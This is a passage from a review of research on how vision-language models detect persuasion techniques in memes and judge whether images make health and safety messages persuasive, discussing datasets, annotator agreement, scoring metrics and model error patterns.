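Dimitrov and colleagues followed 26 public Facebook groups on politics, vaccines, COVID-19 and gender equality, and collected memes from their own feeds over several months in 2020. They accepted only a "photograph style image with a short text on top of it", which excluded cartoons, diagrams, pictures without words, and words on a plain background. This rule makes it easier to study how photographs and captions work together, but it leaves out much of what people share as memes. It would also exclude the cartoons that make up over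 two-fifths of VisArgs.

The first round of filtering removed 111 memes and also aimed to remove any that used no technique. Only 36 of the 950 memes in the final corpus have no label, so a detector that flagged every meme as persuasive would be correct for about 96% of them. The corpus can test whether a model names the right technique, but it is of little use for measuring how often the model would wrongly flag ordinary holiday photographs and jokes.

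The annotators then labelled the text first, without the picture. Software extracted the words, and an annotator corrected them and deleted logos, user names and signatures. Three annotators independently marked each technique and the words that expressed it. For the ferry meme, they would have seen only "Reminder: lock your doors tonight", which they might have labelled "appeal to fear" or left unlabelled. All six team members then met and agreed on the final labels for the text.

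Next, three annotators looked at the whole meme. They could see the agreed text labels, so that they would concentrate on techniques that needed the picture. An annotator would now see the families with suitcases and could add "smears". The full team again discussed every meme, including those on which the annotators already agreed. It discarded five memes whose labels it couldn't agree on. The remaining 950 have an average of 2.61 techniques each, and at most eight.

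### What the picture adds

The team labelled each meme twice, once with the picture and once without, so we can compare the counts. Each technique counts at most once per meme.

| Technique | Text alone | Whole meme |
|---|---|---|
| Smears | 263 | 602 |
| Loaded language | 489 | 492 |
| Name calling | 300 | 347 |
| Glittering generalities | 44 | 112 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 57 | 91 |
| Transfer | Not allowed | 95 |
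| Appeal to strong emotions | Not allowed | 90 |
| All 22 techniques | 1,642 | 2,488 |

The share of memes labelled as containing a smear rises from 28% (263 memes) based on the text alone to 63% (602 memes) when the picture is included. The memes and the definition of a smear stay the same, so the difference of 339 is a fairly direct measure of what a reader of the words alone would miss. A text-only model that reproduced the text labels perfectly would find only about 44% of the smears in the whole memes. In the 2024 contest, which used 10,000 English memes, the count rises from 2,838 to 5,159 when the picture is included.

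Some of the extra smears labelled in the second round may have been in the text all along and missed in the first round. The count for loaded language rose by only three, which suggests that few smears were missed this way. But this is weak evidence, because annotators in the second round were looking for techniques that needed the picture.

The picture's contribution can also be simple. In one meme, the annotators marked "HATE" in the text as loaded language and "TERRORIST" as name calling. The picture shows that the words are a dialogue and that one speaker is the American congresswoman Ilhan Omar. The annotators then added "smears", because the dialogue attacks her, and "reductio ad Hitlerum", because the meme discredits hating Trump as something terrorists do. Here the picture mainly identifies the target, which a model could do by recognising a face. That is much easier than working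 out why families on a ferry ramp might look threatening. The counts don't separate these two kinds of contribution.

They also don't show what the words add to the picture. The team wanted to label the pictures alone as well, but the captions were part of the image files.

### Partial credit for near misses

Hierarchical F1, which the 2024 contest introduced for memes, gives a model partial credit for labelling a smear as name calling, because both techniques attack someone. Ordinary F1 counts that label as just as wrong as "repetition".

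Let $Y$ be the annotators' labels for a meme and $\hat{Y}$ the model's. We first expand each set by adding every group and subgroup that its techniques belong to, and write the results as $\uparrow Y$ and $\uparrow\hat{Y}$. Andrushko and colleagues leave out the category at the very top, "persuasion", since every technique belongs to it and any answer would earn credit. Precision and recall then work as usual, but on the expanded sets:

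$$hP = \frac{|\uparrow\hat{Y} \cap \uparrow Y|}{|\uparrow\hat{Y}|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|\uparrow\hat{Y} \cap \uparrow Y|}{|\uparrow Y|}.$$

Their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$hF_1 = \frac{2\,|\uparrow\hat{Y} \cap \uparrow Y|}{|\uparrow\hat{Y}| + |\uparrow Y|}.$$

Suppose the annotators label the ferry meme "smears" and "appeal to fear", while a model answers "name calling" and "loaded language". The sets expand as follows:

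- Annotators: smears, ad hominem, ethos, appeal to fear, pathos, justification, logos (seven items).
- Model: name calling, ad hominem, ethos, loaded language, pathos (five items).

They share ad hominem, ethos and pathos. Precision is $3/5 = 0.60$, recall is $3/7 \approx 0.43$, and

$$hF_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{5 + 7} = 0.50.$$

The ordinary F1 would be zero because both labels are wrong. If the model had answered only "smears", which is right but incomplete, its hierarchical F1 would be $6/10 = 0.60$. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean a model gets half the techniques right.

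The contest's official score for a whole test set adds up the overlaps and the set sizes across all memes before dividing. Say that the test also contains a meme whose only label is "loaded language", and that the model gets it right. This meme adds two shared items, two from the model and two from the annotators, so the combined score is $2 \times 5 / (7 + 9) \approx 0.63$. Averaging the two memes' separate scores would give 0.75. The official method gives more weight to memes with many labels. (A third version averages over techniques and groups, so that rare techniques count as much as common ones.)

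The official method also gives no credit when a model correctly names no technique in a meme, because the meme then adds zero to every sum. Andrushko and colleagues include a "No Propaganda" label, so their test counts this answer.

### How far annotators agree

Dimitrov and colleagues checked the quality of their final labels by measuring how closely each annotator's own labels agreed with the final ones. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, discounts chance agreement. The three annotators scored 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, an average of 0.77.

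The 0.77 average compares each annotator with final labels that the annotator had helped to decide. In earlier work on news articles, Da San Martino and colleagues report both this kind of comparison and a direct one between annotators. Two pairs of annotators who worked independently reached only 0.24 and 0.28, while the same people scored between 0.39 and 0.74 against the final labels. Annotators in that study also had to mark the same passage to count as agreeing, so we can't infer what the figure for memes would have been. The gap does suggest that two of the meme annotators would have agreed much less than 0.77 before the discussion. In the Ukrainian study, which compared its two annotators directly, the mean kappa was 0.404.

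The news annotators seldom disagreed about how to label a passage. More often, one of them had missed it. In the first round, 11,122 instances were marked by only one annotator, and the annotators kept 53% of these after discussion. The meme team reports the same pattern. If careful annotators miss this many instances, a whole team probably misses some too, so some of a model's apparent false positives may be correct.

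Annotators seem to agree more when they choose from a shorter list of techniques. For *BanglaRhet* (2026), they chose the most prominent of seven persuasion labels, including "none", for each segment of a Bangla political speech, and reached a kappa of 0.71. Training and discussion also help. For *The Persuasive Memescape* (Kumari, Shinde and Ekbal, 2023), annotators labelled 6,000 Hindi-English memes with rhetorical devices such as metaphor and irony, and agreement rose from 0.59 in a pilot to 0.70 at the end. With longer lists, agreement often stays lower. *ProBel* (2026), which covers 23 techniques in Arabic and English news, reports agreement of about 0.54, even though it compares annotators with the final labels.

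Agreement figures are hard to compare with a model's F1, but *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports F1 scores for both people and models on a recent corpus of Indian news. Trained annotators who marked 20 techniques had an average F1 of 0.63 against one another, on a small sample of 20 articles. This suggests that a model with an F1 of about 0.6 against one person's labels could be doing as well as a second person would.

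This doesn't limit how high models can score, because final labels are more consistent than one person's and a model trained on a team's labels can learn that team's habits. A very high score would then show that the model predicts how these six people label memes, which is a narrower skill than recognising persuasion. Another team might label the memes differently. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), who include several members of the original team, say that earlier labelling projects relied on rules of thumb that nobody had thoroughly discussed. Annotators' politics can also affect the labels. In preliminary tests, Da San Martino and colleagues found that ordinary annotators were unlikely to mark propaganda when they agreed with it, so the researchers hired professionals.

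### Technique and intent

Even perfect labels would describe how a meme persuades but not why somebody made it. A charity might put a photograph of a hungry child above the words "She can't wait until Monday." This is an appeal to strong emotions, but most people would consider it legitimate. The guidelines' example of a slogan, "Vaccines. It isn't always about you", reads as a plea to get vaccinated. The ferry meme would keep the same labels if a teacher reposted it as a warning.

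Dimitrov and colleagues agree that a technique doesn't make a meme propaganda, and they chose not to label memes as propagandistic because that would have required them to determine intent. Andrushko and colleagues likewise call the techniques an "analytical lens" and regard the Ukrainian memes as grassroots resilience. On this view, the labels are an aid for people who will do the rest of the analysis. They can be useful because a moderator can look at a word marked as loaded and disagree, whereas the verdict "manipulative" gives her nothing to check.

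However, this defence separates technique from intent too sharply. The guidelines define a smear as "an effort to damage" a reputation, and obfuscation as the use of deliberately unclear words. An annotator can't apply either definition without guessing what the maker was trying to do.

The distinction is also easy to overlook when applying the labels. One task in the 2024 contest is only to decide whether a meme contains any persuasion technique, and the two possible answers are "propagandistic" and "non propagandistic". By that rule, the charity's appeal is propaganda. Kumari and colleagues avoid this by having annotators first decide whether a meme aims to persuade, then rate its influence from highly negative to highly positive, and label its techniques separately.

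## How well models name the techniques

The largest public test of technique labelling took place in 2024, before most current vision-language models existed. For SemEval-2024 Task 4, Dimitrov and colleagues released 10,000 labelled English memes, and 48 teams submitted systems. Most teams trained their own models on the English data. The test set contained new English memes and, as a surprise, memes in Bulgarian, Macedonian and Arabic. In one subtask, teams labelled techniques using only a meme's text, and in another they labelled the techniques in the text and image together.

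### A winner that ignored the pictures

The team HierarchyEverywhere had the best English result on the whole-meme subtask, with a hierarchical F1 of 0.746 against 0.707 for the runner-up. Its system used only the memes' text. Labeling every meme "smears" would have scored 0.447.

This result seems to suggest that the pictures don't matter, yet the annotators found nearly twice as many smears once they could see them. The label counts explain much of the puzzle. The annotators gave the English memes 16,629 technique labels from the text alone and 23,052 from the whole meme. If all the text labels carried over, the words already accounted for 72% of the final labels. A system that labelled the words perfectly and ignored the pictures would then have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.72, for an ordinary F1 of

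$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.72}{1 + 0.72} \approx 0.84.$$

Ordinary and hierarchical F1 are different scales, but a text-only system clearly had plenty of room to win.

A system that uses only the text can also predict labels that depend on the image. Smears occur in just over half of the memes when text and image are taken together, so a model trained on these labels can learn to add "smears" to any text that sounds hostile. HierarchyEverywhere came twelfth on the subtask about words alone, with a score of 0.643, but did better on the subtask whose labels depended partly on images it hadn't used. Always answering "smears" also scores higher on that second subtask, at 0.447 compared with 0.369, so part of the team's gain probably reflects how common smears are.

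HierarchyEverywhere's win shows that a system can do well on the English test without using the pictures, but not that using them would have hurt. The system trained on additional datasets and used a classifier designed for label hierarchies, and either could account for its lead.

*BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that came third in English and first in all three surprise languages. GPT-4 wrote a description of each meme, and a trained text classifier took that description and the meme's words as input.

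| Language of the memes | Labels already present in the words | Always "smears" | Words only (HierarchyEverywhere) | Words and description (Abaskohi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72% | 0.447 | 0.746 | 0.705 |
| Bulgarian | 59% | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.627 |
| Macedonian | 52% | 0.555 | 0.357 | 0.637 |
| Arabic | Not comparable | 0.486 | 0.437 | 0.526 |

The words-only system did worse than always guessing the same answer in all three surprise languages. Both teams used Google Translate to turn the words into English, so poor translation may explain why both scores fell, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between them, which probably comes from the pictures. Annotators found smears in 320 of the 436 Bulgarian memes when they looked at the whole meme, but in only 41 when they looked at the text alone.

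Teams' systems differ in many ways, so the tests that Abaskohi and colleagues ran on their own system are more informative than comparisons between teams. On the English development memes, the text classifier RoBERTa scored 0.667 from the words alone. Adding numerical features from an image encoder lowered the score to 0.652. Adding GPT-4's description instead raised it to 0.699, and adding both raised it to 0.711. In a similar comparison, the open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.626 with words and picture, while Vicuna, the language model inside it, scored 0.627 with the words alone.

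These differences are small, but they fit the earlier finding that models use a picture's meaning more easily when someone has put it into words. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that image encoders learn to represent what is visible but little of its metaphorical meaning.

### Ukrainian wartime memes

The 2024 systems learned from thousands of labelled examples. Andrushko and colleagues (October 2026) tested VLMs zero-shot on two sets of memes with Ukrainian text.

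The first set contains 200 native wartime memes collected in early 2026 from sources such as Telegram channels and an online meme archive. One is captioned "A monument to 'Vladimir Lenin founding Ukraine'", followed by a list of materials, "bronze, granite, Alzheimer's". It presumably mocks Vladimir Putin's claim that Lenin created Ukraine, and its labels are smears and loaded language. A viewer who doesn't know about the claim would struggle to tell who is being smeared.

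The second set consists of American memes from the 2021 corpus. The researchers erased the English words with software, translated them with GPT-5, and placed the Ukrainian text on the pictures. They checked all 200 memes in the original test set and kept 158. Most of those they rejected had badly placed text.

Two trained native speakers labelled the native memes independently, and a curator settled their disagreements. Their kappa averaged 0.404 but varied widely across labels. They agreed well on which memes used no technique (0.776), moderately on smears (0.511) and appeal to fear (0.506), and poorly on transfer (0.279) and loaded language (0.149). The figure for loaded language is low partly because the label was rare.

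Each model received the names of the 22 techniques, plus the option "No Propaganda", and had to list those that applied. The researchers ran every test with the words alone, with the image alone, and with the image plus its words typed out in the prompt. The table gives hierarchical F1, calculated with the contest's official method.

| Model | Translated: words | Translated: image | Translated: both | Native: words | Native: image | Native: both |
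|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.537 | 0.305 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.416 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.326 | 0.337 | 0.342 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.288 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.556 | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.384 |

For comparison, the researchers simulated a guesser that assigns labels at random, each as often as it occurs in the data. It scored 0.376 on the translated memes and 0.256 on the native ones. The native set is harder even for a guesser, so GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 0.613 to 0.384 overstates how much worse it did. Its lead over guessing still fell by almost half, from 0.237 to 0.128. Gemma's words-only score of 0.288 on the native memes is barely better than guessing, since the guesser's score varied by about 0.025 from run to run.

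Adding the picture to the words raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by only 0.057 on the translated memes and 0.041 on the native ones.

### Flagging too much

On the native memes, the models often reported techniques that the annotators hadn't found. When Qwen3-VL-4B was given both image and words, nearly three-quarters of its labels (counting families as well as techniques) were wrong (precision 0.272, recall 0.396). Its precision on the translated memes was 0.569. When a native meme had no technique, the model's most frequent wrong answers were loaded language, slogans and exaggeration, which are broad labels that could fit almost any emphatic sentence about a war.

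Adding the picture made this worse for the two Qwen models. Averaged over memes, so that those with many labels don't count for more, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the native set fell from 0.388 with the words alone to 0.276 with the image added. Andrushko and colleagues think the model treats wartime imagery, which might be just a tank or a flag, as further evidence of persuasion. But GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma did slightly better with the picture by the same measure.

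The researchers link the over-flagging to culturally unfamiliar content, but their comparison can't establish that because only two of the 158 translated memes have no technique. A model therefore has almost no chance to raise a false alarm about a harmless meme in that set. Even a model that over-flagged everywhere would have fairly high precision on the translated memes and low precision on the native ones. Testing the explanation would require running the models on familiar American memes that use no technique.

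The two Qwen models also flagged too little. Given only the text of the translated memes, each answered "No Propaganda" for 31 of them. Without that option in the prompt, the smaller model named techniques for 23 of the 31, while the larger one mostly returned an empty list. Whether a model flags too much or too little evidently depends on its input and the answer options in the prompt.

Language alone doesn't explain the gap between the two sets. As a control, Andrushko and colleagues ran the models on the original English versions of the same 158 memes. With image and words, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.603 in English and about 0.613 in Ukrainian, and Gemma's scores were also nearly identical. The Qwen models scored lower in Ukrainian. Qwen3-VL-4B had the largest drop, from 0.578 to 0.483, when it was given only the image. Its score fell by 0.04 when the prompt contained the words, so part of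 its problem was probably reading Ukrainian text in an image.

The control rules out translation as the main cause for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma, but the two sets still differ in topic, mix of labels and who labelled them. A six-person team discussed every American meme, while two annotators and a curator handled the Ukrainian ones.

### Two explanations of the same answer

A moderator who receives the label "smears" will want to know what the model based it on. Andrushko and colleagues used the Qwen models to compare two ways of finding out. The simpler way was to prompt the model to list the words that supported its answer. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the model's score for its answer and works backwards through the network, dividing that score among the input words according to how much each contributed.

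The words the model listed often differed from those LRP found. About a third of the words that only the model listed were emotional, compared with about 13% of those that only LRP found. Roughly a third of the LRP-only words were neutral, such as ordinary nouns and dates. GPT-4o sorted the words into these categories, and its labels matched people's on 80% of a small sample. Models' explanations of their own answers seem to favour words that sound persuasive, whether or not those words most influenced the answer.

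LRP isn't a perfect record of the model's reasoning either. Its results depend on the rules for dividing responsibility, and it often assigned weight to punctuation and minor words. It also traced only the text in this study. For the ferry meme, it could assign weight to "lock" and "doors" but not to the suitcases, so it would miss the combination that makes the meme a smear.

The researchers also looked at answers with very low scores and found that the two methods often agreed on which words the model had used, sometimes completely. They conclude that the models identify the right cues and then choose the wrong label, for example by confusing smears with name calling. That is plausible for techniques so close in meaning, but the agreement alone doesn't prove it, because the methods could also agree if the model had used the wrong words.

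### Arabic memes and a rare label

*ArPoMeme* (May 2026) replaces the long list of techniques with three yes-or-no questions about political memes: whether the meme sets "us" against "them", whether it is hostile to a group, and whether it calls for action. It tested Llama 3.2, Qwen3-VL-8B and AIN, a model built for Arabic, on 549 labelled memes.

Only about 19 of the 549 memes contain a call to action. The table compares the models with two hypothetical detectors at identifying calls to action and hostility.

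| Detector | Hostility: F1 | Calls to action: F1 | Calls to action: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.511 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| AIN | 0.543 | 0.000 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.584 | 0.000 | 0.936 |
| Flags every meme | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Flags no meme | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Llama's results match those of a detector that flags every meme, for both hostility and calls to action. Qwen3-VL and AIN found none of the 19 calls to action. Both were also less accurate than a detector that flags nothing, so they probably flagged some memes that had no call to action.

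The comparison also makes the hostility scores look less impressive. About a third of the memes are hostile, so flagging every meme as hostile gives an F1 of 0.51, and Qwen3-VL's 0.584 is only a modest improvement. Its best result, 0.766 on us-versus-them framing, is also only a modest improvement, because more than half of the memes have that framing and flagging every meme would score about 0.71.

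When Qwen3-VL missed a call to action, it often said that the meme expressed an opinion without calling for anything. The annotators' guidelines count symbols such as a raised fist as well as words like "boycott", so some of these errors may come from the model using a narrower definition. The annotators also found calls to action hard to label. On a sample of 100 memes, agreement among three of them was 0.39 for calls to action, compared with 0.52 for us-versus-them framing and 0.51 for hostility. The result is good evidence that these models can't do the task as set, but there are too few examples and the labels are too uncertain to show reliably how far the models fall short.

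It also missed group conflict when a meme conveyed it through symbols or ideological references. It mistook harsh criticism for hostility and overlooked hostility expressed as irony.

### Larger and newer models

The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems now available. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 550 memes from the 2021 contest. It used ordinary F1, which gives no credit for near misses, so its scores are lower than hierarchical scores would be for the same answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.314, GPT-4o 0.423, GPT-4.1 0.475 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.492.

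Larger models clearly do better, and the prompt can also help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 0.592 when the researchers led it through structured reasoning about the emotions in a meme and how they relate to its context. The same approach raised GPT-4.1's score by only 0.02.

The newest model with published results on the 22 techniques seems to be Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The closest test of 2026 models is in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), which asked four of them whether memes were harmful. The 354 test memes come from HarMeme, a dataset largely about COVID-19. The table reports accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless memes (guessing scores 0.5).

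| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.52 |

A much smaller system that the researchers trained on HarMeme reached 88.0%. The general models were at a disadvantage because their prompt defined harmful content only as content that causes or could cause harm, which didn't specify where the annotators drew the line. These results don't measure how well the same models would name techniques, since a meme can be harmful without using any of the 22 techniques or use several and be harmless. They show that strong general ability doesn't guarantee agreement with a dataset's labels, and that models of the same generation can differ widely, though all four have since had successors.

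### Why the scores are low

Three explanations for the errors come up repeatedly: the models lack cultural knowledge, the labels are unreliable, or the models are bad at combining a picture with its words. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the evidence supports each for some of the errors.

If models fail because they lack cultural background, supplying it should help. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and Kabir, 2026) tested this by asking 13 VLMs to explain each of 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi, with and without a short note on its cultural context. The note raised the average score, assigned by another language model, from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5. Closed models mostly failed by misidentifying a person or reference, while open models more often lacked broader cultural knowledge. Errors about wordplay and the sound of words were the hardest to fix with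 a note.

A context note can reveal part of the explanation, so some of that gain may not reflect better understanding. But the improvement appeared for every model and language, and it makes the cultural explanation of the Ukrainian results more credible. That explanation can't account for the middling performance on American memes, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro was surely trained on a great deal of text about American politics in 2020, yet it scored below 0.5 without the special prompt.

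Models also do badly on plain text, where there is no picture to misread, as we would expect if the labels are to blame. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) tested models zero-shot on single sentences, and one set of F1 scores for GPT-4.1-mini ranged from 0.21 to 0.34. *ProBel* asked only whether a news sentence or social media post contained any propaganda technique. Its scores average the F1 for "yes" and "no", and random guessing gets just under 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.646 in Arabic and 0.657 in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.505 and 0.673. In each language, at least one open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than both.

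The labels probably follow conventions that no model can fully infer from instructions, and small models sometimes happen to match them. This is more likely than such small models understanding propaganda better than GPT-5. Training results also suggest that the labels follow conventions, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 0.763 in Arabic and 0.735 in English. A model can't learn purely random errors, so at least part of what looks like noise must be consistent habits of the annotators. In the Ukrainian test, the prompt gave the models only the techniques' names, without the guidelines that explain, for instance, that transfer applies only to images.

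Unreliable labels don't fully account for the over-flagging, however. The two Ukrainian annotators agreed most on which memes used no technique, and Qwen3-VL-4B made most of its false alarms on those memes. These are also the most harmful errors for a platform, because the memes are ordinary jokes.

The third explanation is that models reason poorly across picture and words. If so, they should gain less from the picture than people do. In the 2021 corpus, which supplied the translated memes, the annotators' label count rose from 1,642 to 2,488 when they saw the pictures, while GPT-4.1-mini's score rose by only 0.057. Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement with structured reasoning is also consistent with this explanation, since the prompt added no information about the memes. Neither result is conclusive, because more labels don't translate directly into a higher F1, and the reasoning prompt may have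 helped with the words as much as with the picture.

Fixing this weakness would still leave many errors, because the models already disagree with annotators about which techniques the text alone uses. For American memes, the labelling conventions are probably the biggest obstacle. For the Ukrainian ones, missing background knowledge probably adds many errors, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other differences between the two sets.

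A better-designed test could do so. *MemeBench* (2026) scores a model's explanation of a meme separately for what is visible, who or what it shows, the background knowledge it needs and the reasoning that connects them. Technique labelling has no equivalent yet. A simple start would be to run the same models on the Ukrainian memes four times: with the technique names only, with the annotators' guidelines, with a note on each meme's background, and with both. If the guidelines raised scores the most, the low scores would mainly reflect how people define the techniques. If the notes did, developers would have to supply much local knowledge before a detector could be useful outside the cultures its model handles best.

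## Judging whether an image supports its message

Naming a meme's technique doesn't show whether the technique works. Two memes can both appeal to fear, and one may frighten people while the other makes them laugh. Other researchers therefore give a model an image and a message, such as "Do not smoke", and ask whether the image makes the message persuasive. The model doesn't have to infer the message from the image.

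### How viewers rated the images

*PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the main dataset for this task, Personalized Visual Persuasion. It has 28,454 images for 596 messages, each of which recommends a behaviour, such as "Fasten your seatbelt". GPT-4o wrote the messages and reasons to follow them, using nine persuasion strategies. Eight are positive and negative versions of four appeals, which concern how others would see the viewer, how the viewer would feel, how other people would feel, and any other consequences. The ninth, bandwagon, is the suggestion that everyone is doing it. For each reason, the researchers generated one image with DALL-E and found another through Google. They removed Google results with a lot of text, as well as any images that didn't convey the intended reason.

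The raters were 2,521 people recruited through a Korean survey company. Each rater saw the images for one message, imagined that they did not already follow it, and rated from 0 to 10 how much each image made them want to follow it. Four people rated each image, and their agreement was slightly below chance (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged −0.027). Kim and colleagues consider such differences central to the dataset, which also records each rater's personality and values so that others can study how the same image affects different people.

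Scores depended heavily on the message. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, while those for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. Kim and colleagues suggest that people respond better to behaviours that are easy and seem necessary. But 2,521 raters for 596 messages is only about four per message, so "Do squats" may have happened to get four people who give low scores. In either case, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the picture is bad. An earlier dataset, *ImageArg* (2022), avoided this problem by asking people to rate a tweet's text alone and then the text with its image, so that the difference between the two ratings shows what the image adds.

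### GPT-5 on the clear cases

Park and Kim built their yes-or-no test from these ratings. For 178 of its 562 pairs, all four raters gave scores of 8 to 10 (High), and for the other 384 they all gave scores of 0 to 2 (Low). Each model had to answer "yes" if the image was persuasive for its message and "no" if it wasn't.

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 69.57%, a precision of 51.01% and a recall of 98.88%. These figures are enough to reconstruct its answers:

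| | Raters: High | Raters: Low |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: persuasive | 176 hits | 169 false alarms |
| GPT-5: not persuasive | 2 misses | 215 correct rejections |

GPT-5 missed almost none of the persuasive images, but it also called 44% of the unpersuasive ones persuasive (169 of 384). Its accuracy was barely above the 68.3% that a model would get by always answering "no". The other models had the same tendency:

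| Model | Hits (of 178) | False alarms (of 384) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 176 | 169 | 51.01% | 98.88% | 69.57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 173 | 219 | 44.13% | 97.19% | 60.14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 158 | 183 | 46.33% | 88.76% | 63.88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 160 | 235 | 40.51% | 89.89% | 54.98% |

People don't reproduce these labels perfectly either. Park and Kim showed the pairs to 141 new raters, all online workers who had passed quality checks. Their verdicts matched the labels 77.81% of the time.

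The over-prediction persists when the test includes less clear cases. On 4,531 pairs with looser agreement, GPT-5 had a recall of 93.99% and a precision of 46.01%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model that reasons before it answers, also over-predicts, with a recall of 96.63% and a precision of 44.91% on the original 562 pairs.

Harsh raters and unpopular messages can't fully explain why models call more images persuasive than people do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, compared each score with the same rater's other scores. A score in the rater's top quarter counted as a vote for "persuasive", and one in the bottom quarter as a vote against. In one example, a 7 from one rater became a "no" and a 5 from another became a "yes". Because each rater saw only one message, this method compares images for the same message and largely removes the effect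 of an unpopular message such as "Do squats". About half the images in the resulting test set were persuasive. Four small open models still identified between 81% and nearly 100% of the persuasive images, but only 50% to 61% of the images they labelled persuasive were correct.

GPT-5 and these open models have all had successors, so the figures may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### Colour, composition and content

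Park and Kim defined nine Visual Persuasive Factors to find out what people and models respond to. These are measurable features of an image at the perceptual, compositional and semantic levels.

The perceptual factors are colour and brightness. One measure of colour is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the image with colour $i$. It is low for an image in a single shade and high for one with many different hues. Another measure, colourfulness, reflects how strong and varied the colours are. Park and Kim also checked whether the image's main colour was among three that GPT-5 expected for the message. For brightness, they took the average lightness $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and used $x$ as the score for positive strategies and $1-x$ for negative ones. A dark picture thus scores well as a warning.

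The four compositional factors concern position. Park and Kim used the program DeepGaze IIE to predict where people will look. They measured how much of this predicted attention falls near the centre of the image, and how much near the four points where lines dividing the image into thirds would cross. They took the same two measurements for the part of the image that shows what the message is about.

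The semantic level has three yes-or-no factors. The first is whether the image shows a key object from the message, such as the knife in "Be careful when using a knife". To check this, software picks out the nouns in the message, and an object detector looks for them in the image. The other two factors are whether the image contains a person and whether it contains visible text.

Most perceptual and compositional differences between High and Low images were small. High images had somewhat greater colour entropy and slightly more predicted attention near the centre (34.9% against 32.3%). The clearest difference was that the main colour matched GPT-5's expectations for 53.4% of High images and 38.3% of Low ones.

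Park and Kim found that the key object mattered most. The odds of a High label were 3.36 times as high with the object as without it, so if an image without the object had a 25% chance of being High, one with it would have a chance of about 53%. A person in the image made no clear difference, and visible text was associated with lower persuasiveness.

The table compares these odds ratios with those for false alarms. The model columns cover only images that raters considered unpersuasive, and show how much each feature raises the odds that the model calls them persuasive. These columns are based on a slightly larger set of 834 pairs. Asterisks mark ratios that don't differ significantly from 1, the value that indicates no effect.

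| Feature present | Raters: High | GPT-5: false alarm | GPT-5-mini: false alarm | Gemma 3: false alarm | Qwen2.5-VL: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key object | 3.36 | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.12* | 1.78 |
| Person | 1.25* | 1.53 | 1.92 | 1.76 | 2.24 |
| Visible text | 0.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 1.27* |

The contrast between raters and models is sharpest for text in the image. Text lowers the odds that raters find an image persuasive, but raises the odds of a false alarm from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemma 3. The models may judge an image persuasive simply because a slogan makes it look like an advertisement, while people can also see that the advertisement is a poor one.

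The presence of the key object is harder to interpret because it helps predict both the raters' verdicts and the models' mistakes. A detector that ignored it would lose useful evidence. But some of its apparent effect on raters may come from the messages, because Park and Kim's calculation accounts for people and text in the image but not for which message it illustrates. Safety messages often name something easy to photograph, such as a knife, and viewers may accept them more readily whatever the picture. On the other hand, "Look up videos of military dog training" also names an obvious object, yet its images averaged only 1.87. A good photograph of a dog would contain the key object but still not make most people want to look up the videos.

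People's reports of what influenced them are not conclusive. The 141 new raters gave all nine factors, including text, higher influence ratings for High images than for Low ones, perhaps because people who like a picture credit everything in it.

### Telling the models what to look for

If models give certain features too much weight, an instruction might correct them. Park and Kim wrote an instruction for each factor, and most of them presented the factor as evidence that depends on the context. For people in the image, they told the model to treat their presence as "neutral by default" and count it only if it clearly helped the particular message. GPT-5's false alarms fell from 169 to 150, and its hits fell by two. Qwen2.5-VL's false alarms fell from 235 to 142, but its hits also fell, from 160 to 126.

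The gains may have little to do with the factors themselves. Each of the nine instructions raised precision for GPT-5-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, so perhaps any reminder to weigh evidence carefully makes these models less likely to answer "yes". Gemma 3 gained most from the instruction about colour, which reduced its false alarms from 183 to 144 and its hits by only two. An instruction that covered all nine factors helped Qwen2.5-VL but slightly lowered the F1 of GPT-5 and Gemma 3.

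The 2025 workshop version of the study also tested direct object cues. When a detector had found the key object, the prompt named it as verified evidence of what the image contained. F1 fell by between 0.6 and 1.7 points for all four models, so they evidently didn't need help finding the object.

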